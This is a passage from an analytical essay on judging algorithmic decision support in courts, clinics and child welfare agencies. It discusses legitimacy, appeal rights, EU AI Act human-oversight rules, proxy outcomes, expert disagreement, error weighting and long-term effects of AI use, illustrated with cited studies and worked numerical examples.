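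Barocas and colleagues argue that software should be compared with a bureaucracy, not with one person's mind. They are responding to the common argument that software deserves no special suspicion because people are black boxes too. Employers, lenders and public agencies seldom let one official decide as they please. They set rules, require reasons and provide ways to correct mistakes because officials can be biased and hard to read. Software that takes over part of this work should come with the same protections.

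These protections guard against two kinds of arbitrary decision. An institution may apply its rules inconsistently, or it may consistently apply a rule that makes no sense, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A model trained to predict an outcome can still have the second fault, even though it relies on a fact only if the fact helps to predict. Some facts predict well but are still wrong to hold against a person. For example, many US states limit how much car insurers can consider a death in the customer's family, even though the financial strain may make a claim more likely. The outcome the model predicts may also be a poor match for the institution's purpose.

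Barocas and colleagues then ask how accurate a prediction must be before an institution may act on it, but they offer no threshold. Typical models in use have an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to someone who will have the outcome than to someone who won't, so random guessing gives 0.5. If a family wrongly loses a child to foster care, it will be little comfort to them that no better prediction was possible.

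They don't reject prediction in general. When a bank uses a model to detect credit card fraud, for example, legitimacy matters less because the bank bears most of the cost of errors. They want institutions that make high-stakes decisions about individuals to show how the predicted outcome serves goals that everyone affected can accept, validate the system's accuracy in use, and give people some recourse.

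Asking about legitimacy first makes sense when no level of performance could justify the method. Otherwise, legitimacy depends partly on performance, as the demand for validation implies. The agency in Grimon and Mills's trial could defend using a risk score much better after the trial found fewer injuries to children. Before that, it had good reason to run a trial but not to adopt the score permanently.

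### Notice, reasons and appeal

One automated system that decided whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver had a field for foot problems. According to Barocas and colleagues, an assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. Decision support should handle such cases better than automation, since an official can consider facts that the form leaves out. But the official has to learn those facts, often from the person concerned.

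People need to be told that the institution used a model and what information went into it. They also need reasons specific enough to check. A defendant can't do much with "your risk is high", but if the court says that the score includes a pending case, the defendant can show that the case was closed. In Kentucky's old score, a pending case added 7 points. Wrongly adding or omitting one could move someone between 7 points (moderate risk, with a recommendation of lenient bail) and 14 (high risk).

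An appeal has to reach somebody with the time and authority to change the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who face fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. People may need the same protections when an official decides their case with the help of a score, because the official may simply have accepted the score.

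In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people view decisions made about them by different combinations of humans and software. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out property to holidaymakers. Many wanted a civil servant who would listen to them, and nearly all wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken. In a later experiment, 223 online participants read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI decided which owners to warn, while in the other, the AI flagged addresses and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided.

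Participants rated the civil servant with the AI as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone and, in an exploratory analysis, as having more integrity. Higher ratings for ability and integrity were associated with a stronger belief that the process was fair. But average ratings for benevolence were below the neutral midpoint in both cases, at −0.49 for the civil servant with the AI and −1.68 for the AI alone on a scale from −3 to 3.

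The experiment had no version with a civil servant working alone, so it can't show whether people would have preferred to do without the AI. Some earlier studies in which a person only supervised an AI found no clear benefit. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the difference may be that the civil servant made the final decision. But participants saw only a description of an imaginary process. A city whose staff approved every flag without looking could publish the same description and would probably get the same ratings. A city can learn from the ratings what people want from the process, but it has to check separately whether the process provides it.

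### Answering for decisions one cannot assess

Giving a person the final decision also makes that person responsible for it, at least formally. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, discuss the *responsibility gap*, which occurs when an AI's decision wrongs someone and no human meets the conditions for being responsible. The best-known question is who should take the blame, but a doctor who has lost control of a decision may also be unable to justify it to her patient or meet her profession's standards. Making her legally liable would let the patient sue her, but it would not give either of them an explanation of the decision.

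Pozzi and Santoni de Sio adopt two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the *tracking* condition, the whole system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, including patients. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person must understand what the technology can really do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does. A system in which the doctor approves every diagnosis fails the tracking condition, because nothing a patient tells her can change the result.

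The way an institution assigns blame can also change decisions. Albright attributes the rise in lenient bail to the recommendation, which protected judges from some of the blame for mistakes. If a judge followed it and the defendant committed a crime, part of the blame could go to the legislature. A judge who departed from it and was wrong would be more exposed. In Kentucky, this encouraged the leniency the legislature wanted. In a hospital, the same incentive could lead doctors to accept advice they have good reason to doubt.

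Kentucky's legislature set the goal and its judges applied it case by case. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines this division of labour, mainly through the example of an employment service. Senior officials choose an algorithm to serve social goals, such as lower unemployment, and local staff decide which job seekers get training. If staff can overrule the algorithm without limit, senior officials cannot control which goals the service achieves.

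Even a strict limit on overrides may not stop staff from making outcomes less equal than the algorithm's recommendations. Suppose that an algorithm considers 10,000 job seekers and recommends training for 500 women and 500 men. If staff may change only 1% of the decisions, or 100, they can still move 50 places from women to men. The service then trains 450 women and 550 men.

Staff can't pursue goals that nobody has explained to them. For example, a caseworker might give training to the people most likely to find a job, when the service meant it for people with few qualifications. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend defining caseworkers' role clearly and telling them the service's goals. They also suggest choosing the algorithm that would do best if staff overrode it in the most damaging way. This seems too cautious where the service has records of how staff behave, but it could be useful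 for a new system.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. INNOQ's *Article 14* explains that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which includes monitoring them, intervening and overriding their output. Two of the more demanding provisions, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, require that overseers be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and remain aware of automation bias.

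The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices according to National Law Review, it is 2 August 2028.

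Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, argued in 2022 that people are unable to oversee government algorithms in the way the rules require. The rules depend on officials noticing when an algorithm is wrong, which participants in those experiments could not reliably do. He also warned that the rules can make matters worse, because having an official present makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and gives the agency someone to blame. He proposed that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, and then show evidence that their planned oversight will work.

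Evidence from real courts partly supports him. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Some judges have the ability that oversight rules assume, but a court can't presume that any particular judge does.

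Article 14 avoids part of Green's criticism because it makes developers responsible for enabling good oversight. But a developer can enable people to understand a system without checking that they do, and a doctor who knows about automation bias can still accept wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Until regulators settle this, a developer might comply by providing good documentation and an on-screen warning.

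### Limits on a system or measures of its quality

Someone could accept all these demands and still deny that they are standards of quality. A speed limit restricts how people may drive a car, but a car isn't better engineered because its owner obeys the limit. Similarly, fairness and a right of appeal might restrict how decision support may be used, while its quality depends only on how good the decisions are.

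Some demands of fairness, legitimacy and responsibility are absolute. If an institution may not use a method at all, extra accuracy can't make up for that, and a single score that adds legitimacy to accuracy would be misleading. But most of the others come in degrees. Two systems can both be lawful while one has a smaller gap between groups, gives reasons that people can check more easily or corrects more of its mistakes.

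These differences can also affect how many decisions are right in the end. Suppose one system gets 820 of 1,000 decisions right and allows no appeals. Another gets 800 right at first, but appeals correct 50 of its 200 errors and overturn none of its right decisions, so it ends with 850 right. An evaluator who treated appeals as a restriction from outside the system, and scored only the first decisions, would choose the less accurate system.

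Barocas and colleagues go further and say that a process of modest accuracy can still be good if it considers the right facts and lets people contest the result. How much accuracy to give up for these qualities is a question of values, and the people who would bear the extra errors should have a say.

### Design rules

Before introducing a system, an institution should decide which groups it will report on separately and how large a loss to any of them would make it stop using the system. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to excuse whatever loss it finds. It should also record every override, who made it, and which group the person affected belongs to. Kentucky's courts would have needed to know both the judge and the defendant's group to discover that the gap between groups came mainly from differences between judges.

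The institution should publish the system's purpose and the name of whoever chose it, so that critics of the goal don't have to argue with the caseworker who applies it. Caseworkers need to know that purpose too. When a decision turns out badly, the institution should ask whether it was reasonable given the information available. It should apply the same test whether the caseworker followed the system's advice or overrode it, because otherwise the safest course for caseworkers is always to follow it.

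Appeals should go to someone who did not make the first decision and who can consider evidence other than the score. Since people with more money or education may be more likely to appeal, the institution should also review a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed.

Finally, institutions should test their overseers. An agency could give an official 250 closed cases whose right answers it knows, with a wrong recommendation in 50 of them. If the official corrects 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and overrides 10 of the 200 right ones, the oversight reduces errors. If the official corrects only 5 and overrides 10, the agency would make fewer errors without the oversight, and it needs to change the training, the interface or the overseer before it can claim that a person is in control.

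## What counts as a good outcome

An agency can test an official on closed cases only if it knows the right answers. Measuring complementarity or appropriate reliance, and running trials of support in real use, also require known answers, because each compares decisions with a recorded outcome. The clinic eventually learned the right answer for all 1,000 of its cases, but courts, hospitals and child protection agencies often have only a rough substitute for the right answer, or several experts who disagree.

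### When the record measures something else

A court wants to know who will commit a crime, and a child protection agency wants to know which children are in danger. Their records instead show whom the police arrested and which children the authorities later took into foster care. Arrest and foster care are *proxy outcomes*, measurable quantities used in place of the outcome that matters. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls a measure *valid* if it closely reflects the concept its designer meant to measure. The paper puts validity before fairness, because a model that treats groups equally in predicting arrests may not do so in predicting crimes.

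Proxies are particularly unfair to people who notice something the records leave out. Suppose a caller describes fresh bruises on a child whose family has no history with the agency. The tool relies on past records, so it gives the child a low risk score. The social worker investigates anyway, finds that a relative has been hitting the child, and arranges for the relative to move out so the child can stay at home. An evaluator who uses foster care placement to measure whether a child was in danger will count the investigation as a false alarm and the low score as correct, because the worker's intervention made placement unnecessary.

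Two problems distort a decision-maker's score: *outcome measurement error*, where the record differs from what people care about, and *intervention effects*, where the decision changes the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes both and lists three others: selective labels (outcomes recorded only for some cases), past decisions that favoured some kinds of case, and unrecorded facts that influenced both decision and outcome. Experiments in which people count objects or estimate the nutrients in food avoid all of these except measurement error, because the participant's answer can't change the truth. These experiments are easier to score but less like the work of a court or hospital.

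Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a predictive tool to help staff decide which child welfare reports to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the tool alone with workers who used it, and scored both on the outcomes that the tool predicts. In their first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. The county then sent them new data, with fewer duplicate identity numbers and different rules for excluding cases. With these data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They also object to the comparison itself, because the tool predicts long-term removal from home, while workers look mainly for immediate danger.

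The law can even require workers to depart from a score. In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, the tool did not use the new allegation against a family. But workers there must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history, and they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation wouldn't amount to abuse or neglect.

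The choice of outcome also affected what the trial could find. If Grimon and Mills had used the agency's own records instead of hospital records, they would have found no clear benefit. New reports about the same children fell by about 5%, which was not statistically significant. Only 2% of children were removed to foster care, so the trial had about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. The hospital evidence is also uncertain. If the tool had no effect on injury admissions, a difference at least as large as the 21% fall would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

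Arrest is an equally doubtful proxy. If a parole officer rates a man as dangerous and he commits an assault but isn't arrested, the rating looks like a mistake. Researchers have often tried to avoid this by counting only arrests for violent crimes, where the police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. The share that led to an arrest varied widely by offence and place. A tool trained on arrests could therefore severely underestimate the risk from some groups, such as sex offenders. Police records alone can't correct this, and they omit crimes that nobody reported.

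### Checking a proxy

People usually defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with other measures of the outcome that matters. The Allegheny tool's developers found that children with a high predicted risk of removal to foster care were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, and argued that foster care was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern with the Colorado tool. Guerdan and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, in which a developer trains a model on one proxy and tests it on several others.

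This is good evidence that the score contains information about harm, but weaker evidence about the cases where workers override it. A proxy that is accurate on average can still be wrong in the cases where a worker noticed something unusual. The two proxies, new reports and removals, can also share a fault, because both depend on which families people report, and poorer families are more likely to face a new report whatever the real risk to the child.

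Chouldechova and colleagues proposed the *Oracle Test*, which can expose a bad proxy before anyone builds a tool. Designers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. Even with a perfect forecast of foster care placement, a worker would not know which children are in danger tonight or which families would benefit from a visit. The test can identify this gap but can't measure how large it is.

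A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how wrong the proxy would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the clinic's record of right answers is only a proxy. The AI alone matched the record in 800 cases, and the assisted doctor matched it in 770. In 65 cases, the doctor overruled an AI answer that matched the record. If the record was wrong in 16 of those 65 cases and right everywhere else, the AI was right in 784 cases and the doctor in 786.

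The clinic could ask a specialist to re-examine those 65 cases. It should add the 35 in which the doctor matched the record and the AI didn't, because checking only the doctor's apparent mistakes would favour the doctor. That makes 100 cases to check instead of 1,000.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Sometimes the recorded answer is only someone's judgement. For example, websites train models on people's ratings of whether a comment is toxic. Guerdan and colleagues note that such labels can vary substantially with the rater, the context and the instructions. A radiologist's reading of a scan is also a judgement. If an evaluator uses it as the right answer, an "error" may only mean that two radiologists disagreed.

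The simplest remedy is to ask several experts and take the majority view. This works well if each expert is usually right. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if each expert is usually wrong, voting makes the label worse. If 100 scans each contain a faint tumour that any one expert has a 40% chance of noticing, a majority of three will find only about 35 of them.

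Suppose one doctor finds 70 of the tumours with an AI's help and another finds 20. If their errors are also independent, the first will agree with the majority label about 44 times and the second about 59 times. An evaluator who used that label would prefer the worse doctor and conclude that the AI had misled the better one.

In *adjudication*, the experts discuss the cases they disagree about, or a more senior expert decides. This helps if someone overlooked a detail or didn't know the patient's history. But all three experts would miss about 22 of the 100 tumours, so they wouldn't discuss those scans or refer them to a senior expert. Discussion can also end with everyone deferring to the most senior person. If the adjudicator has seen the AI's answer, the label is no longer an independent test of the AI. And if the experts disagree because they define a disease differently, adjudication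 only settles which definition to use, not whether it is right.

Later follow-up is the best remedy when there is a fact to discover. A biopsy, or another scan a year later, can show that all three experts were wrong. But follow-up takes time, and doctors tend to order biopsies only when they already suspect something, so the selective labels problem returns. A tumour that is visible after a year may also have been absent from the first scan, in which case the doctor who found nothing was right. For some questions, such as whether a comment was toxic, waiting doesn't help.

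A clinic could combine the three methods by using the majority label where experts agree, adjudicating the rest without revealing who or what gave each answer, and following up a random sample that includes cases on which everyone agreed. It should also keep the individual opinions so it can repeat the comparison with different labels. If the assisted doctor beats the AI with every set of labels, the disagreement between experts doesn't affect the choice of system. If the ranking changes, the clinic shouldn't claim that either is more accurate.

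### Good decisions that end badly

Even an outcome that nobody disputes can be a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Suppose two emergency doctors each send home 200 patients with chest pain, each with a 1% risk of a heart attack in the next month. Both doctors are right to do this because the hospital beds would do more good for other people. On average, two of each doctor's patients will have a heart attack, but each doctor has about a 13% chance of seeing none and about a 14% chance of seeing four or more. A hospital that judged the doctors by results might praise one and investigate the other, even though they decided in the same way.

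Scoring by result still has advantages. Nobody has to judge what the doctor should have thought, and luck evens out over enough cases, though the number needed can be large. By the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need about 2,300 patients for each doctor to tell one whose discharged patients have a 1% risk from one whose patients have a 2% risk.

The alternative is to ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew or could easily have found out. What the doctor could have found out matters because a doctor who asks no questions can still draw a sensible conclusion from very little information. Unlike a comparison of results, this standard can apply to a single decision. But reviewers who know that a patient died tend to think the death was easier to foresee than it was, an error called *hindsight bias*. The hospital can reduce this bias by hiding the outcomes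 from reviewers and mixing cases that ended well with cases that ended badly. The hospital also needs a record of what the doctor saw at the time, including the AI's output. Even then, reviewers will probably compare the decision with normal practice in their profession, which may be wrong.

Results are the best way to discover that doctors and reviewers share a mistaken view of risk. If reviewers approve every discharge but 3% of the patients have heart attacks, both groups were wrong about the risk. A hospital should therefore use results to choose between systems, where it has thousands of cases, and judge a doctor's decision in a single case by whether it was reasonable. The rational benchmark combines the two approaches, which is why the clinic's ideal doctor could get 100 of the 400 disagreements wrong without making an unreasonable decision.

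### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which system is better. In another 1,000 referral decisions, a miss is a failure to refer a sick patient, and a false alarm is an unnecessary referral. The last two columns use one false alarm as the unit of harm.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Harm if a miss counts double | Harm if a miss counts five times |
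|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | 140 | 200 | 260 | 440 |
| Assisted doctor | 30 | 200 | 230 | 260 | 350 |

If a miss does *w* times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI does 60*w* + 140 units of harm and the assisted doctor does 30*w* + 200. The AI does less harm when *w* is below 2, and the assisted doctor does less when it is above 2. An evaluator who reports only accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally harmful (*w* = 1), perhaps without realizing it.

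Before arguing about the weight, the clinic should check whether it can change the AI's balance of misses and false alarms. The AI recommends a referral when the probability of disease is above some threshold, and the developer can lower that threshold, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. If a lower threshold gave 30 misses and 190 false alarms, the AI alone would do less harm than the assisted doctor at every weight.

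Developers often set the weight given to misses by default, when they choose the threshold with the highest accuracy. They have no special claim to choose it, since they suffer neither kind of harm. Doctors know more about what each error does to patients, and Ferrario and colleagues treat acceptable trade-offs between errors as part of a field's own standards. But a doctor who fears blame for a miss may set the weight too high.

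A patient at the clinic faces the risks of both a miss and a needless referral, so there is a good case for letting her choose how to weigh them, though within limits, because her referral may delay someone else's. That doesn't work in child protection, where a miss harms the child most, but a needless investigation may be intrusive and traumatic for the whole family. Neither the parents nor the child can decide for everyone how to weigh the two errors, so a publicly accountable body should decide and explain its reasons.

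Time can be measured on the same scale as errors, as it is in the net complementarity gain. The assisted doctor refers 30 more sick patients than the AI and 60 more healthy ones, so specialists see 90 more people. If each visit takes half an hour, that is 45 hours the specialists could have spent on other patients. Workload is harder to put on that scale because its harm doesn't rise evenly. Ten extra alerts may take ten minutes of a nurse's time on a quiet day but make her miss an emergency on a busy one. A limit on alerts per shift would handle this better than a fixed penalty per alert.

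Dignity is even harder to weigh against other outcomes. Suppose an agency could save an hour per case by refusing to hear from the families it investigates, and use the time to reach more children. If the agency treats a hearing as worth some number of staff hours, saving enough hours will always justify abolishing it. Many people would say that the agency owes each family a hearing, however much time it would save without one. Hearings do take staff time, and a child may come to harm because nobody had time to visit. That is a reason to weigh the length of hearings against other uses of the time, but the right to a hearing should not depend on that calculation.

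### Value outside the AI's own task

These calculations also assume that the evaluator has chosen the right task to score. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that research on clinical decision support often concentrates on the wrong task. They call the usual measures TRAP, for trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task. These measures suit an experiment in which the AI gives an answer, the clinician accepts or rejects it, and nothing else happens.

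In practice, clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation, or choose which parts to follow based on how urgent the case is. Advice that they study carefully in an experiment may also reach them in practice after they have ordered the treatment, when it is useless. They also use the AI in ways nobody planned, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

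The AI's task may also be only a small part of the clinician's. Suppose an AI wrongly warns that 20 patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a doctor orders a blood test for each. If she is scored only on detecting sepsis, she acted on wrong advice 20 times. But if the tests reveal another serious illness in four patients, those four are better off. An experiment that ended with the sepsis diagnosis would measure neither this benefit nor the cost of the other 16 tests.

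Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to measure what clinicians are ultimately trying to achieve, in conditions close to real work. For example, radiologists could write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of agreeing or disagreeing with the AI's. They also warn that results for an AI used as an alert may not apply to one used as a colleague. This is a reason to be cautious about reviews that average over many kinds of system.

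Their paper sets out a position but doesn't measure how much value the usual tests miss. The child protection trial supports their position, since workers made better decisions without following the score more closely. But Grimon and Mills found this by measuring harm to children, not by asking workers what they found useful. A tool that helps a doctor justify her decisions may be valuable to her but bad for patients if it makes her mistakes harder to challenge. Researchers should look for unexpected uses and then test whether they benefit patients.

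Sivaraman and colleagues consider well-judged trust and reliance essential when an opaque or error-prone system performs a task that lives depend on, and they don't propose abandoning the older measures.

### Weighted scores, minimum requirements and deliberation

An institution that measures several kinds of outcome still has to choose one system. It could combine the outcomes into a single weighted score, as Grimon and Mills did with their index of harm. The index covers six kinds of hospital visit, including urgent admissions, injuries and visits with an explicit diagnosis of maltreatment. They measured each in standard deviations to put all six on a common scale, then weighted them equally.

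Giving the six outcomes equal weight involves a judgement about severity. Urgent admissions were about 45 times as common as visits with a maltreatment diagnosis, so one visit with that diagnosis raises the index far more than one urgent admission. This is sensible if the visit is a sign of much worse harm. The weighting also made some difference to the results. The fall in the index was just statistically significant (p = 0.046), while a simple count of the relevant visits fell by 13%, which was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.100). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes before the trial but not the way to combine them, though they found broadly similar results with several other methods.

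Combining outcomes into a single score always produces a ranking, and readers can recalculate the score with their own weights if the evaluator publishes the separate results. But a large gain in a minor outcome can hide a loss in an important one.

Minimum requirements prevent this. If the clinic accepted no more than 40 misses and 220 false alarms in 1,000 cases, the assisted doctor would pass and the AI alone would fail. Ferrario and colleagues similarly consider complementarity worth having only if the system also respects other values, such as accountability and patients' trust. But strict limits can exclude a system with 41 misses and 20 false alarms, even though almost everyone would prefer it to one that passes with 40 misses and 220 false alarms. Requirements are therefore best kept for the few things an institution would refuse to trade away, with weights used for the rest.

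Someone has to choose the numbers for both methods. In *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (2023), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues want frontline workers, community members, developers, managers and policymakers to discuss a tool's purpose before anyone builds it. Coston and colleagues sketch questions for such a discussion. Participants describe the decision, say what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future, and compare this with the outcomes in the agency's data. In child protection, they might want to know whether a child will suffer harm in the next year, but find that the data contain only new reports and removals.

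Such groups don't necessarily reject the technology. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses. But Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that pressure from employers and differences in power can prevent an honest discussion, and that an agency may ignore the conclusions. The young children with the most at stake are unlikely to take part, and the participants may not agree on a weight.

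Panel members may not need to agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example of 1,000 referrals, the choice depends only on whether a miss is more than twice as bad. If the members propose weights from 3 to 10, all of those weights favour the assisted doctor. The clinic should calculate the weight at which the choice changes before the panel meets, so that the members can spend their time on disagreements that would affect the decision.

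## How much of the system to include, and for how long

Once a clinic has agreed how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, it still has to decide where in the system to count these errors. A model's accuracy is too narrow a standard because patient outcomes also depend on the doctor. The doctor's accuracy with the AI may also be too narrow, since specialists, managers and budgets affect outcomes too.

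An evaluator can draw the boundary of the system in three places. The *pair* is one person, one AI and the protocol between them. The *workflow* is everything that happens to a case from its arrival to its outcome, including the work of other staff. The *institution* also includes the people who set the goals, buy the software and decide the budget.

### More correct referrals, fewer sick patients seen

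Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic are sick enough to need a specialist, and that the specialists have 250 appointments for every 1,000 patients. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients referred | 200 | 260 |
| Healthy patients referred | 50 | 90 |
| Right decisions | 850 | 870 |
| Sick patients seen by a specialist | 200 | 186 |

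The doctors make more correct decisions with the AI and miss 60 fewer sick patients. But the specialists were already fully booked, and they now have 350 referrals for 250 appointments. If they see patients in order of arrival, about 74% of those they see are sick, down from 80%, so they see 14 fewer sick patients. The waiting list also grows by 100 for every 1,000 patients at the clinic. Even if the AI had added only the 60 correct referrals, the specialists would see just 10 more sick patients than before.

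The hospital could instead use the AI's risk estimates to decide whom the specialists see first. If only 30 of the 100 patients left waiting were sick, the specialists would see 230 sick patients. The same AI would then help, because the hospital had changed what happens after the referral.

A randomised trial could miss the problem. Suppose half the clinic's doctors get the AI, each half sees 1,000 patients, and all the doctors refer to the same specialists, who have 500 appointments for 600 referrals. The specialists will see about 217 sick patients from the assisted doctors and 167 from the others. The trial shows a gain of 50 because the assisted doctors' patients have taken appointments from the other doctors' patients, but giving the AI to every doctor would mean a loss of 14 per 1,000. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* warns of this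 problem where patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds, and suggests randomising whole sites. That works only if each site has its own beds or specialists.

### Algorithmic bureaucracies

The number of appointments is also a choice. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, criticises studies that treat a budget as fixed and ask only who should benefit from it. The money spent on data and models could instead be used to help more people, and he cites work by Perdomo showing that helping more people is sometimes better than choosing the recipients more accurately. Suppose the money for the clinic's AI could pay for 60 more appointments. The doctors could then refer 60 more patients without the AI, and if 35 of them were sick, the specialists would see 235 sick patients in total, slightly more than with the AI and a sorted waiting list.

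Narayanan's main argument is that researchers should ask how to design *algorithmic bureaucracies* rather than whether an algorithm is fair by itself, because a fair algorithm can still lead to unfair decisions. By algorithmic bureaucracies he means public or private organisations in which senior officials make policy, and software and front-line staff together apply it to individual cases.

Narayanan disputes nearly all of the process many technologists imagine, in which officials state a goal, machine learning finds the best policy for reaching it, and software applies that policy. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators seldom agree on their values in advance and discover them by choosing between concrete policies. But developers need a stated objective to build a model, and they may choose whatever is technically convenient if officials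 don't supply one.

Front-line staff also do more than apply the policy. Some judges override risk scores because they consider young defendants less blameworthy, and some officials change the information they enter so the software gives a result they think is just. A study of the human-AI pair might record those officials as agreeing with the AI, even though they decided the case themselves.

A fairness test of a single hiring tool can overlook which applicants are subjected to such tools in the first place. Narayanan observes that employers use automated video interviews and games mainly for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build these tools. If being assessed this way is demeaning, the burden falls mostly on poorer applicants, even though each tool could treat all its own applicants equally and pass every fairness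 test.

Narayanan makes a good case for studying institutions, but he sets out a research programme and gives no standard for ranking one algorithmic bureaucracy above another. He also considers the design of the screen and its explanations at least as important as the model's statistical properties, so he still needs studies of the human-AI pair.

Another reason to look beyond the pair, according to Meyer, is that people shape decision support long before anyone uses it. They decide whether to build it, which years and places the data should cover, which cases to exclude as abnormal, how to analyse the rest and how to present the result. These choices can change the answer. In one study he cites, 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About two-thirds found a statistically significant effect and the rest did not.

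A test of the human and the tool together evaluates only the tool that earlier development choices produced. If doctors do badly with it, the cause may be a decision someone made about the data two years earlier. Evidence on what happens in organisations is also scarce. Meyer cites a review that found 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals, of which only nine dealt with the cost of introducing it.

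| Boundary | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Whether advice improves a person's decisions, and which protocol works best | Whether better decisions lead to better results for patients or applicants |
| Workflow | Delays, queues and extra work for other staff, and where in the process support helps most | Whether the goal is right, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere |
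| Institution | Whether to use AI at all, and who gains or loses across all the institution's decisions | In most cases, which part of the arrangement caused the result |

### How earlier advice affects later decisions

Evaluators must also choose how long to measure. A doctor using an AI for the thousandth time may have learned when to trust it, or may have stopped checking it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. It recommends estimating four effects, which we can illustrate with four large groups of doctors with different access to an AI over a year.

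| Access to the AI | Right decisions on the last day |
|---|---|
| Never | 68% |
| On the last day only | 77% |
| Every day | 73% |
| Every day except the last | 65% |

- The **global effect** compares doctors who always had the AI with doctors who never did: 73 − 68, or +5 percentage points.
- The **immediate effect** compares doctors using it for the first time with doctors who never did: 77 − 68, or +9.
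- The **habituation effect** compares doctors who always had it with first-time users: 73 − 77, or −4.
- The **skilling effect** compares doctors who have just lost it with doctors who never had it: 65 − 68, or −3.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Here the AI still helps after a year, but much less than at first, and doctors who lose it do worse than if they had never used it. The benefit could be fading because doctors accept too much of the advice or because they ignore too much of it, and the paper recommends interviewing them to find out which. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, doctors would need time to learn how to use the AI, and they should learn on practice cases.

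Evaluators need to measure both of the last two effects to separate learning from dependence. For doctors who learn when to trust the AI but get less practice deciding alone, the habituation effect could be positive and the skilling effect negative.

Comparing the first month of a trial with the last isn't enough to measure the skilling effect, because the immediate effect can change too. If the hospital runs short of beds during the year, for example, even a first-time user may gain less from good advice. The paper proposes a *stepped double wedge* trial, which randomly assigns doctors to have the AI throughout, never have it, start at different times, or stop at different times. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial varies only the starting times, so it can't measure the skilling effect.

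A trial that randomises the advice case by case cannot measure most of these effects, because every doctor has the same mixture of cases with and without it. Even its estimate of the global effect can be wrong. Suppose that regular use makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with an AI that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it is right in a given case. In yes-or-no decisions, every 100 extra agreements correct 80 wrong decisions and make 20 right ones wrong, so the habit raises accuracy by 12 points. If doctors see the advice in only half their cases, they develop only half the habit, and a long trial will miss 6 of the 12 points. If false alarms instead lead doctors to ignore the AI more with use, the same design will overestimate the benefit.

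The Wisconsin bail trial had this design. A statistical test found no sign that earlier scores had affected later decisions, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

### Loss of skill

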